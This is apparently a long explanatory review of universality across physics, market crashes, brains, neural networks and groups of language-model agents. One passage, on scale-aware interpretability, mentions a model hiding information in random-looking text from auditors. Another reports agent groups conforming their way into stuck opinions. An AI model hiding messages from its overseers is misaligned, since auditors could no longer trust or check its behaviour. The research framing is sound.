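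Another argument uses the symmetries of the horizon. Very close to the horizon, the equations become so simple that symmetry determines the radiation, so any short-distance physics that respects the symmetries gives the same result. However, the derivation assumes a horizon with a sharp, fixed position, and it ignores the star's collapse and the black hole's slow evaporation.

In the last argument, physicists repeat Hawking's calculation with an altered dispersion relation, which links a wave's frequency to its wavelength. They alter it for very short waves, to represent unknown physics, and still find heat radiation in both black holes and fluids. But the result requires alterations that are smooth, keep every wave slower than light and level off at the shortest wavelengths. In many theories of quantum gravity, such short wavelengths may not be well defined.

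The table summarizes the scores.

| Criterion | Critical points | Equivalence principle | Horizon symmetries | Dispersion relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Universality | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Physical plausibility (applies to realistic systems) | High | Low | Low | High |
| Comprehensiveness (covers many measurable quantities) | High | Low | High | Low |
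| Empirical support | High | None | None | Some |
| Integration (robustness and universality have a consistent basis) | Yes | No | No | No |

Gryb and colleagues give the most weight to integration. At a critical point, the flow to one fixed point explains both why a magnet's microscopic details don't matter and why the magnet agrees with a fluid. None of the arguments about Hawking radiation provides a single explanation of this kind. The dispersion argument represents all short-distance physics by one simple function, which is why it applies to so many systems but covers so few theories of quantum gravity. It is the only one of the three arguments with experimental support, all of it from fluids and other laboratory systems where physicists already know the short-distance physics.

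### Crashes as critical points

For stock-market crashes, the systems we can study are past crashes, and the one we cannot study is the next crash. Crashes are hard to explain with standard models, which treat price changes as random steps of moderate size. By one estimate, the odds of the fall on August 31, 1998 were one in 20 million under these models.

In 2000 Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette proposed that a crash resembles a critical point. Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, show that the model combines ordinary economics with an analogy from physics. The economic part says that investors hold a risky stock only if its price rises fast enough to make up for the danger. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per day of a crash that hasn't happened yet. The price p then follows

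log[p(t)/p(t₀)] = k ∫ h(τ) dτ

where the integral runs from t₀ to t and k is roughly the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. If a crash would cost 20% and the hazard rate is 1% a day, the price has to rise by about 0.2% a day.

The physical part places traders in a network. Each one tends to copy the neighbors' decisions to buy or sell, as spins in the Ising model tend to line up, and a crash occurs when imitation spreads so far that a large group sells at once. A magnet's susceptibility grows as a power law near its critical temperature, and the model gives the hazard rate the same form:

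h(t) ≈ B|t − tc|^(−α)

Time replaces temperature, and tc is the most probable time of the crash. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette adopted this formula by analogy, and Jhun and colleagues point out that nobody derived it from the behavior of traders.

Prices also tend to swing faster and faster before a crash. To reproduce this, the model makes the exponent a complex number, which adds oscillations whose period shrinks by a constant ratio. If the ratio is 2, the peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before the crash, and someone who had seen the first three could work out the date. In physics, such oscillations arise in systems that look the same only at certain magnifications. A hierarchy can have this property, for example when each trader influences several others, who each influence several more.

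In the model, markets can crash without an outside shock because a tiny disturbance can spread through the whole market once imitation connects traders at every scale. Jhun and colleagues consider this a causal explanation, because changing the network would change the outcome. The model also suggests why halting trade might not help. The New York Stock Exchange stops trading for 15 minutes when the market falls by 7%, but this doesn't change the network and may warn everyone at the same time.

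However, crashes don't share a critical exponent. Fits to the crashes of 1987 and 1997 gave values within 5% of each other, but the value for 1929 was substantially different. Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister examined 88 years of Dow Jones data and found no value that stood out. Johansen and his coauthors had written that the values should be comparable if large crashes are critical points. Sornette responds that universality is generally much weaker in systems out of equilibrium. Jhun and colleagues conclude that crashes are not a universality class in the physicists' sense and are alike only in a looser way, through the accelerating oscillations.

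This limits what we can learn about one crash from another. A physicist who knows an alloy's class can take its exponent from another material in that class, but an analyst can't apply the exponent from the 1987 crash to the next one. The analyst has to fit the exponent to current prices, along with the date of the crash and five other constants. A formula with seven adjustable constants will fit many rising price curves, including some that don't end in a crash.

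The forecasting record is mixed, and Jhun and colleagues call the model only "possibly" predictive. They report that the oscillations before the 1987 crash are visible to the naked eye, but such oscillations are much easier to find afterward than to recognize in time. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a version of the theory to forecast that US stocks would generally decline from early 2003 into 2004, but the S&P 500 index rose by about a quarter in 2003. Sornette's group did better in 2015, when it reported having identified a Chinese stock bubble before it burst that June. Judging whether such warnings beat chance would require counting all the warnings and all the crashes.

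They also use the oscillations to infer that the traders' network is approximately hierarchical. This inference is harder to justify than one from a class to its exponent. Sornette lists several mechanisms that produce such oscillations and expects there are others. If many microscopic arrangements lead to the same pattern, observing the pattern does little to identify which of them is present.

### Evidence of membership

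Rodriguez notes that physicists have extended the word "universality" beyond critical phenomena only by analogy. He explains carbon dioxide's exponent in two steps, and universality supplies only the general premise about all critical points of the same kind. The premise about carbon dioxide itself has to come from examining carbon dioxide.

Physicists can fairly easily establish that a new alloy belongs to the Ising class. X-rays reveal how its two kinds of atom are arranged, which identifies the order parameter, and the type of bonding usually indicates how far the forces reach. Neither step requires measuring an exponent, so the reason for putting the alloy in the class is independent of the behavior physicists want to predict. For black holes, the corresponding premise is that their short-distance physics meets Unruh and Schützhold's conditions or similar ones. Experiments on more fluids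 would strengthen the general premise but provide no further evidence that black holes meet such conditions. For crashes, the general premise itself fails, at least for exponents.

The independent evidence can be incomplete, as it is for water. Partial evidence could help in the harder cases too. For example, astronomers can test relativity's symmetries with light from distant explosions, which provides evidence about the conditions for Hawking radiation even though the radiation is undetectable. Trading records might show whether investors copy one another in a hierarchical pattern.

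But the evidence has to concern the features that determine the universality class, and these may be as hard to notice as the weak forces that distinguish a gas of atoms from a gas of photons.

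## Do brains and artificial neural networks belong to the same universality classes?

An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units, loosely called neurons, pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. If brains and these networks belong to the same universality class, their activity should have the same critical exponents. Researchers can test this by recording the activity of both, and most of the evidence so far comes from bursts of activity called avalanches.

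### Avalanches in the cortex

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded from pieces of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes. As *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* describes, tissue they had grown in culture produced bursts of activity on its own, while slices stayed silent until the researchers added drugs that stimulate neurons. They called a burst between two silences a neuronal avalanche. Its size S is the number of large voltage swings at the electrodes, and its duration D is the number of consecutive time steps it lasts. Both seemed to follow power laws:

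P(S) ~ S^(−τs), P(D) ~ D^(−τd)

*Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* gives their value of the avalanche-size exponent τs as about 3/2 and their suggested value of the duration exponent τd as 2. With these exponents, an avalanche ten times as large is about 32 times less likely, and one that lasts ten times as long is 100 times less likely.

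A simple model called a branching process has the same exponents at its critical point. In this model, each active neuron activates m others on average. If m is below 1, avalanches die out quickly, and if it is above 1, some grow without limit. At exactly 1 there are avalanches of every size, and Beggs and Plenz measured a value of about 1. The model's critical point belongs to the mean-field directed percolation universality class. Directed percolation describes activity that spreads from unit to unit and cannot restart once it has died out, and "mean-field" means that distances between units don't matter.

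A third exponent, γ, describes how the average size of an avalanche grows with its duration:

⟨S⟩ ~ D^γ

If an avalanche's duration nearly determines its size, the avalanches longer than D are the same ones that are larger than about D^γ. Their share of the total falls as D^(−(τd−1)) if we count by duration, and as D^(−γ(τs−1)) if we count by size. The two powers must be equal, so

γ = (τd − 1)/(τs − 1)

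Exponents of 3/2 and 2 give γ = 2, so avalanches that last ten times as long are a hundred times as large.

Later recordings gave mixed results. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* confirmed a size exponent close to 1.5 in rats and monkeys and found that a power law fits better than several alternatives. But in *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings*, Dehghani, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2012) found no clear power laws in cats, monkeys or humans once they applied stricter tests.

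The state of the brain may explain some of the disagreement. *Signatures of brain criticality unveiled by maximum entropy analysis across cortical states* (2020) describes a 2019 comparison of cortical states by Fontenele and colleagues. Neurons fire largely in synchrony during deep sleep but not in an alert animal. Avalanches consistently satisfied the relation between the exponents at an intermediate level of synchrony.

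The exponents themselves had changed, though. *Whole Brain Network Dynamics of Epileptic Seizures at Single Cell Resolution* (2022) reports that γ was about 1.28 in the 2019 data and about 1.3 in an earlier study of cortex in a dish. In the paper's recordings of whole zebrafish brains, the exponents τs and τd varied widely, but most of the recordings satisfied the relation, and γ was again close to these values. γ is the best candidate for a universal property of neuronal avalanches, if there is one.

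### Power laws without a critical point

Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, showed that power laws can easily appear in recordings of brain activity. They counted peaks in the recorded signals and got distributions that looked like power laws, but the fit depended on how large a peak had to be to count. Artificial random signals gave similar results.

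Researchers therefore began to rely on the relation between the exponents. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* calls avalanche exponents meaningless as evidence of criticality unless they satisfy it. But satisfying the relation isn't sufficient evidence either. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) applied Fontenele's tests to two simulated systems that are not at a critical point. One is a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the other consists of unconnected neurons that fire at random, at a shared rate that drifts up and down. All 32,000 distributions they examined passed the test for a power law, and the exponents also satisfied the relation for many choices of the largest avalanche to include.

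The derivation above suggests why, since it requires three power laws and a close link between duration and size but doesn't assume a critical point. Over a short range, many curves look like power laws. Destexhe and Touboul accept that their two systems would fail the test if experimenters could follow the largest avalanches in an unlimited system, which they can't. Some of the fits in the 2019 study covered durations only up to 15 to 25 time steps.

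None of this refutes the claim that the cortex operates near a critical point, but it means that matching exponents in brains and artificial networks would be weaker evidence of a shared universality class than matching exponents in carbon dioxide and a magnet. Physicists know how to bring those two systems to their critical points and have taken measurements very close to them.

### Avalanches across layers

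Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) looked for avalanches in artificial networks in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*. Their main example has 3,000 layers of between 25 and 1,000 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function, tanh, to the sum. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that leaves weak signals almost unchanged and keeps strong ones between −1 and 1. The network is untrained, and its weights are random numbers with a variance of σw²/N, where N is the number of neurons in a layer.

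On average, each layer multiplies the square of a weak signal's strength by σw². If σw² is below 1, signals fade as they pass through the layers. If it is above 1, they grow until tanh limits them. The critical point is σw² = 1.

In this network, layers take the place of time. The researchers feed in a random input of fixed strength and record the signal's strength in each layer. The avalanche lasts as long as the signal stays stronger than the input. Its duration D is the number of layers it lasts, and its size S is proportional to the signal's total excess over the input's strength in those layers. If the input has strength 0.10 and the next four layers have strengths 0.12, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09, then D is 3 and S is proportional to 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06.

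They collected about four million avalanches for each layer width, drawing new random weights after every 5,000 inputs. The sizes followed a power law over more than three powers of ten, and the durations over more than two. The exponents, extrapolated to infinitely wide layers, were τs = 1.34 for size and τd = 1.53 for duration.

These values are close to those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet whose regions flip in sudden jumps as an outside field slowly changes. Experiments on one magnetic material gave 1.33 ± 0.05 and 1.50 ± 0.07. The network also approximately satisfied the relation between the exponents. At a width of 1,000, the relation predicts γ = 1.59, and the team measured 1.53 directly. A second method, based on the principle that the average profiles of short and long avalanches should coincide after rescaling, gave 1.58 ± 0.11.

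A finite network needs a σw² slightly above 1, and the team chose the value for each width that made the power laws straightest. This weakens the result a little, because the straightness is partly a product of that choice, although the team didn't select for any particular exponent.

The team then examined three ResNets, which are image-recognition networks with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. The avalanches gave a γ of about 2, which fits mean-field directed percolation. The power laws were less clean than in the tanh networks, and the largest avalanches departed from the expected scaling. Signal strength in a ResNet varies so much between operations that the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each. This change in the definition of an avalanche could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network.

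The critical point does seem to matter for learning. A tanh network with 300 layers learned to recognize handwritten digits only if its initial weights lay in a region that begins near σw² = 1, where signal strength responds sharply to small changes in the weights. Across different settings, the place where this response peaked and the place where learning began had a correlation of 98%, and a harder set of images gave 99%. (The researchers measured accuracy only on the images they used for training.)

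Ordinary networks don't sit exactly at the critical point. Each neuron usually has a bias, a constant added to the sum of its inputs, and biases blur the transition as a magnetic field does in a magnet. Inputs of normal strength also push the network away from the critical point. Ghavasieh and colleagues therefore call these networks quasi-critical, a term they take from work on brains, where continuous input has a similar effect.

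### A random walk

*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, December 2025) explains where the exponents of the tanh network come from. In a layer of finite width, the random weights multiply the squared signal strength by a factor that varies around its average, typically by 4 or 5 percent with 1,000 neurons. The logarithm of the signal strength therefore takes a small random step up or down at each layer, and at the critical point both directions are equally likely. An avalanche is the part of this random walk before it returns to its starting level.

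After D steps, a random walk is typically about √D from its start, so the area under its path grows as D × √D, and γ is 3/2. The chance that it first returns to its start after D steps falls as D^(−3/2), so τd is 3/2. The relation between the exponents then gives τs = 4/3. The measured values of 1.34 and 1.53 are within about 2% of 4/3 and 3/2.

Betting on fair coin tosses produces the same exponents, with D as the length of a winning spell and S as the sum of the gambler's winnings after each toss. The network's agreement with Barkhausen noise is therefore less remarkable than it looks, because two systems can both resemble a random walk and have little else in common.

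Ghavasieh also concludes that the activation function determines the universality class, through the behavior of its square near zero input. If the square is flat at zero, as it is for tanh, the fluctuations in a weak signal are proportional to the signal's squared strength, which produces the random walk. If the square has a slope at zero, the fluctuations of the weakest signals shrink more slowly than the signals do, and the avalanches belong to the mean-field directed percolation class, with exponents of 3/2, 2 and 2. He designed one function of each kind and simulated both for 200 million steps, and the exponents agreed with the theory.

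In his examples, a slope of only 0.001 separates the two classes. The slope is like a relevant parameter in physics, such as a magnet's slight preference for one axis. A low-level design choice can thus change the class of these networks, whereas changing a magnet's metal from nickel to iron may leave its class unchanged.

It is less clear that a real activation function could produce the second class, directed percolation. Taken as a polynomial, the square of the activation function in his example is negative for inputs between −0.001 and zero, but the square of a real number can't be negative. The theory shows that the class can depend on the activation function, but the simulation doesn't show that a programmer could choose one that gives directed percolation.

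### Brains and networks compared

| System | τs | τd | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex in a dish, 2003 | 1.5 | 2 (suggested) | 2 (from the relation) |
| Later study of cortex in a dish | – | – | 1.3 |
| Living cortex, 2019 | – | – | 1.28 |
| Untrained tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 to 1.59 |
| Untrained ResNets | – | – | about 2 |
| Random walk | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean-field directed percolation | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

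The 2003 exponents for cortex match the class that Ghavasieh and colleagues assign to ResNets, but the later values match neither ResNets nor tanh networks. By those later values, an avalanche that lasts ten times as long is about 19 times as large in living cortex, compared with 34 times in a tanh network and 100 times in a ResNet. Taken at face value, these numbers put brains, tanh networks and ResNets in three different classes.

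The values measured in brains may not reflect the brain's true class, because experimenters record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a circuit. For example, *Neocortical activity is stimulus- and scale-invariant* is based on recordings of about 100 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* attributes the later values to this undersampling. It argues that a network in the directed percolation class can appear to have the lower γ if one observes only some of its neurons. If so, brains could belong to the same class as ResNets.

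A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to both systems. Researchers could record a small sample of units in an artificial network, count events as they do in cortex, and see whether γ falls to 1.3. Ghavasieh and colleagues, who studied tanh networks, instead averaged over every neuron in a layer. They report that networks and brains share the form of the scaling laws, which is a weaker claim than that they share exponents. They have some evidence for this, subject to Destexhe and Touboul's objection.

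### Training changes the network

The artificial networks in the table have random weights, while a living animal's cortex has developed and learned. Ghavasieh and colleagues don't generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task has its own characteristic scales, which drive the network's dynamics away from the critical point. Their exponents therefore describe networks that have not yet learned to do anything useful, unlike the trained networks people use.

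Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, studied very small three-layer networks during and after training. They treated two neurons as linked if their activities were strongly correlated. Early in training, the neurons rapidly formed one large connected group, and in smaller networks this group later broke up. At the end of training, the number of links per neuron followed a power law over a limited range, and Liu and Wang call this final state quasi-critical.

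Their exponent for the number of links between neurons is 1.34. Its agreement with the avalanche exponent is a coincidence, because the avalanche exponent describes the sizes of bursts. Their exponent for the sizes of fully linked groups rose from about 2 at the transition to about 3 at the end of training. Training can therefore change an exponent within a single network by far more than exponents differ between universality classes of magnets.

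### One curve for many sizes

Artificial networks also show regularities in how they learn. During training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models of different sizes on images and chess games, giving each model the amount of data that made the best use of the available computing power. They subtracted the loss that no amount of training could remove, then divided each model's remaining loss and training time by their final values. The curves of loss against training time then nearly coincided for all model sizes.

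The agreement was even closer in runs that gradually reduced the size of the adjustments, as most training runs do. For much of training, models of different sizes differed less from one another after this rescaling than repeated runs of a single model did before it.

A short calculation explains much of this. In many networks, the loss is approximately

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the amount of training data so far, p is the number of weights, and L₀ is the loss that remains however large both become. The formula omits constant multipliers. Training that makes the best use of computing power ends with the last two terms in a fixed ratio, so dividing their sum, the removable loss, by its final value cancels the model's size. Suppose the two terms are equal at the end and μ is 1/2. A quarter of the way through training, the first is twice its final value and the second is the same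 as at the end, so the removable loss is 1.5 times its final value for both small and large models.

This resembles Kadanoff's definition of universality, in which many magnets follow the same curve once the axes are stretched. But the models in each comparison had the same architecture and data and differed only in size, so this is more like comparing large and small samples of one magnet than comparing a magnet with water. The largest model had about 80 million weights, which is small by current standards. The curve also changes if engineers adjust the weights on a different schedule. The agreement broke down when Qiu and colleagues gave larger chess models somewhat more data than was optimal, though this hardly affected the final results.

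### Can one coarse-grain a neural network?

The formula for the loss contains power laws but doesn't explain them. Engineers have found that such scaling laws change little with the details of a network's design, so physicists wonder whether a fixed point is responsible. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) studied this question in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* by working out a renormalization group for a restricted kind of network.

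They treat the function that a network learns as a sum of patterns, or modes, ordered from the easiest to learn to the hardest. Each mode k has a strength λk, which falls as a power of k:

λk ∝ k^(−(1+α))

With P training examples and noise of strength κ, the simplest version of the network learns a fraction λk/(λk + κ/P) of each mode k, so it learns strong modes almost completely and weak ones hardly at all. The number of modes it learns grows as P^(1/(1+α)). If α is 1, a hundred times as much data lets it learn ten times as many modes. Coarse-graining averages over the modes that are hardest to learn and rescales the rest.

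The fixed point is an infinitely wide network, in which the modes don't affect one another. Finite width and some changes to the loss make the modes interact. As the amount of data grows, these interactions matter less, and the network's learning curve approaches that of the infinitely wide one. This is a real case of universality, since different changes to the network lead to the same power law. The calculation shows why this happens, but it covers only networks close to the infinitely wide limit.

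The calculation also differs from ordinary renormalization. In a magnet, each spin interacts mainly with its neighbors, but every mode of a network can interact with every other. The usual exponents that describe how a parameter grows or shrinks are therefore not clearly defined, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues had to introduce a substitute. They acknowledge that nobody has a precise, agreed notion of scale for data or networks.

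Other researchers hope to use renormalization to examine trained networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a research program for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Current tools already describe a network at different resolutions. For example, one may find a single internal pattern for "scientist" that splits at a finer setting into separate patterns for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But these tools don't guarantee that the detail they leave out is harmless.

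Greenspan and colleagues want a method that ranks a network's features by their effect on some behavior and bounds the effect of everything it omits. They call this property separation of scales. An auditor could then know that changing the omitted details would not alter the behavior by more than a stated amount. This would be especially useful if a model could hide information in text that looks random, because careless coarse-graining would discard the details that carry that information.

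They don't claim that neural networks have universality classes. They write that there is no fundamental reason for the space of possible networks to have the necessary fixed points. Even if those fixed points exist, nobody knows how close to one a network must be to count as a member of its class, or whether further training would move it out. Even a coarse description of a network may also need a very large number of features, whereas an ordinary fluid near its critical point has only two relevant parameters. Their program can succeed without universality, since a proven limit on the effect of the omitted details in one network would be valuable even if it applied to no other network.

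### Goals and conduct

Ghavasieh and colleagues call what brains and artificial networks have in common fundamental rather than superficial. Both must pass signals through many stages without letting them fade away or grow until every neuron is at its limit. This is a plausible reason for both to operate near a critical point. But a long telephone line with amplifiers needs the same balance, regardless of the content of the calls.

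Avalanche exponents describe how activity spreads, and systems that behave very differently can share them. Destexhe and Touboul point out that the 2019 study reported the same scaling in freely moving animals, anesthetized animals and slices of cultured cortex. A slice of cortex does not look for food or avoid danger as a rat does. The tanh networks have nearly the same exponents as a crackling magnet, which has no goals.

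We also can't predict what a network will do after training from the exponents it had before. Suppose engineers make two copies of one random network, then train one to name handwritten digits correctly and the other to give a wrong answer every time. The copies would behave in opposite ways after training, even though their avalanches were identical before it. In Woodward's terms, fixing the exponents does not make the remaining details irrelevant to the network's behavior, because changing the weights can still change almost everything the network does.

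Loss curves have a similar limitation. The loss is an average over many predictions, so two models can improve at the same rate and finish with the same loss while making different mistakes. For example, a chess model that plays openings badly could have the same loss curve as one that plays endgames badly.

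## Do groups of AI agents follow the same collective laws as human groups?

Two neural networks with the same loss curve can make different mistakes, but a large group of them might still be predictable if its behavior depends on only a few facts about its members. Researchers have tested this on groups of AI agents, where each agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) that receives a written prompt and replies with a choice. They can put the same question to an agent thousands of times, which they can't do with a person.

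### Following the majority

Suppose each member of a group supports one of two opinions, A or B. Let m be the share that supports A minus the share that supports B, so m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports A. In the simplest model, one randomly chosen member at a time looks at the group and adopts A with probability

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β is the strength of the majority's pull and is unrelated to the critical exponent β. The number h is a bias toward A, and a bias of 0.1 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to m. (Writing βm + h instead only changes the units of the bias.) If β is zero, the member chooses A with probability 1/2.

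Take a group without bias that splits 55 to 45, so that m is 0.1. If β is 0.8, the next member picks A with a probability of 54%. This is less than A's current share, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1.5, the probability is 57% and the majority tends to grow. For small m, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so the dividing line is β = 1. Below it, the group stays close to an even split. Above it, the majority grows until

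m = tanh(βm)

For β = 1.5 the solution is m ≈ 0.86, which means 93% of the group supports A and each member who reconsiders has a 93% chance of picking A. The group could just as easily have settled on B.

A group can hold a lasting majority without reaching full agreement. With β = 1.5, even a member who faces a unanimous group dissents about 5% of the time. In a group of N members with a larger β, the typical number of dissenters is about N·e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 members and 3.5 for a thousand. A group soon reaches full agreement if β is above the threshold, but the expected wait grows exponentially with group size if β is below it.

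This is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every spin responds equally to all the others. Just above β = 1, m grows as √(3(β − 1)). The exponent is one half, as in other theories that ignore fluctuations.

### Choosing between two letters

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether language models follow this rule. They gave an agent a list of random names, each next to one of two meaningless letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The prompt left out the agent's own earlier choice. The researchers swapped the letters at random to cancel any preference for one of them. They recorded the agent's reply and then moved on to another agent.

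Nine of the ten models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, followed the tanh curve fairly well, each with its own β. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Counting ability doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75% at naming the more frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501.

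For most models β fell as the group grew, so there was a critical size beyond which full agreement became impractical. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compared these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a human can maintain, which they put at about 200. With that value, humans fall close to the trend for the models, and the best models exceed the human limit. The comparison is weak, because nobody gave people the same lists or measured a human β. Dunbar's number also concerns relationships, which a group doesn't always need in order to agree, since an audience of a thousand strangers can come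 to clap in unison.

### Opinions a group would not reach from an even split

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. The bias h matters with real opinions. They fitted β and h for each pair in each of nine language models, then plotted P against β(m + h). Nearly all the curves coincided.

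A biased group can have two stable outcomes. When β is 1.5 and h is 0.1, a group that starts evenly split moves to about 95% support for A. But if more than about two thirds of the members start with B, the group settles at about 88% for B despite the bias toward A. Both outcomes exist as long as h is below 0.14 when β is 1.5, or below 0.43 when β is 3.

Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always settled on self-identification. When 35 agents started out favoring biological classification, runs ended with either opinion, and when 45 did, nearly all runs ended with biological classification. Agents running the same model always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. Agents running Llama 3.1 8B always returned to self-identification.

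The fitted constants predicted which groups could get stuck. For each model, the researchers took 20 opinion pairs and started the groups with about 95% of the agents on the side opposed to their bias. The theory's boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side they favored. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could settle on either side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group that gets stuck "collectively misaligned", but the opinion it holds need not be harmful, since the pairs included pizza versus pasta.

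Temporary pressure can also change a group's opinion permanently. When 35 extra agents that always supported biological classification joined the 50 and later left, the group kept the new opinion. On energy, adding even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect. A strong magnetic field can similarly reverse a magnet's direction, and the magnet may keep the new direction after the field is gone.

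β and h are not fixed properties of a language model, however. When the researchers reworded the start of the prompt, the curve kept its S shape but the constants changed, enough that some opinion pairs could gain or lose their second outcome. In these tests β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, although it had fallen for most models in the experiments with letters. The models, prompts and opinions all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear why. But a decline of β with group size can't be a general law even for AI groups.

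### Predicting a group from its members

In both studies every agent saw the whole group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks of 1,000 agents that saw only what their own contacts did. An agent running the small model Mistral 7B read a post, learned how many of its contacts supported it, and decided whether to share it. They measured a single agent's probability of sharing by asking it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers.

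The probability that an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them who had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, an agent passed on a post defending gun ownership 82% of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

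Each time another contact shares a post, an agent in the simulation reconsiders whether to share it. If the agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact has shared and a 30% chance after two, the chance that it has shared by the time two contacts have is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Baumann and Starnini used such probabilities to predict quite accurately how far the posts spread in full simulations, and how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. Their predictions were often badly wrong when they used one averaged curve for all agents.

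The paper points out that this success is to be expected, since its agents have no memory and respond only to the prompt. The experiment mainly tests whether the measurements on one agent included everything that mattered, and it covers only one model, one prompt and four posts.

People may follow different rules from AI agents. When Baumann and Starnini's agents had more contacts, they needed a smaller fraction of them to share a message before sharing it themselves. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype in which the fraction of contacts people needed before adopting it appeared not to depend on how many contacts they had. On Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention.

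In *Physics of Agents* (2026), El, Paeng and colleagues studied richer interactions. Groups of 32 agents, each with its own persona, exchanged short written arguments for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. Some pairs had a friendly connection and others an unfriendly one. Their rule had the same S-shaped curve, but each agent responded only to its own connections. They fitted the rule to opinion changes observed inside groups, so it was not a prediction from one isolated agent.

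With a single constant for the strength of every connection, the predictions were sometimes hardly better than chance. When friendly and unfriendly connections had different strengths, the rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. When given only the starting opinions, it predicted opinions over the whole run with 61% to 77% accuracy. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer also influenced others more than agents with the wrong answer did, unlike the up and down spins in a uniaxial magnet, which influence their neighbors equally.

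Memory also makes group behavior harder to predict. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents met in pairs and each chose one of two words, earning points for a match. The prompt included each agent's recent encounters. Single agents running four different language models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running two of the models tended to settle on "her" and groups running the other two on "his". With Llama 3.1, a single agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay". To predict such results, the researchers had to measure an agent's response to every possible memory, not only its first choice.

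### Cooperation without the human rules

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents directly with people. In an earlier experiment, hundreds of people had repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Two players who cooperated earned 7 points each, and two who defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. The researchers put AI agents into the same networks with the same payoffs, and named the two actions after colors to make the game harder to recognize.

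The nine language models the researchers tried cooperated at very different rates. For the main comparison they used a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so some of the agreement with humans comes from that choice. The AI groups also matched the human groups in ways the researchers had not selected for. In both, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then leveled off, and it was about as common in a regular grid as in an irregular network.

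Individual agents were less like individual people. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The AI agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. On the irregular network, the standard deviations were closer, at 16 points for people and 15 for the agents.

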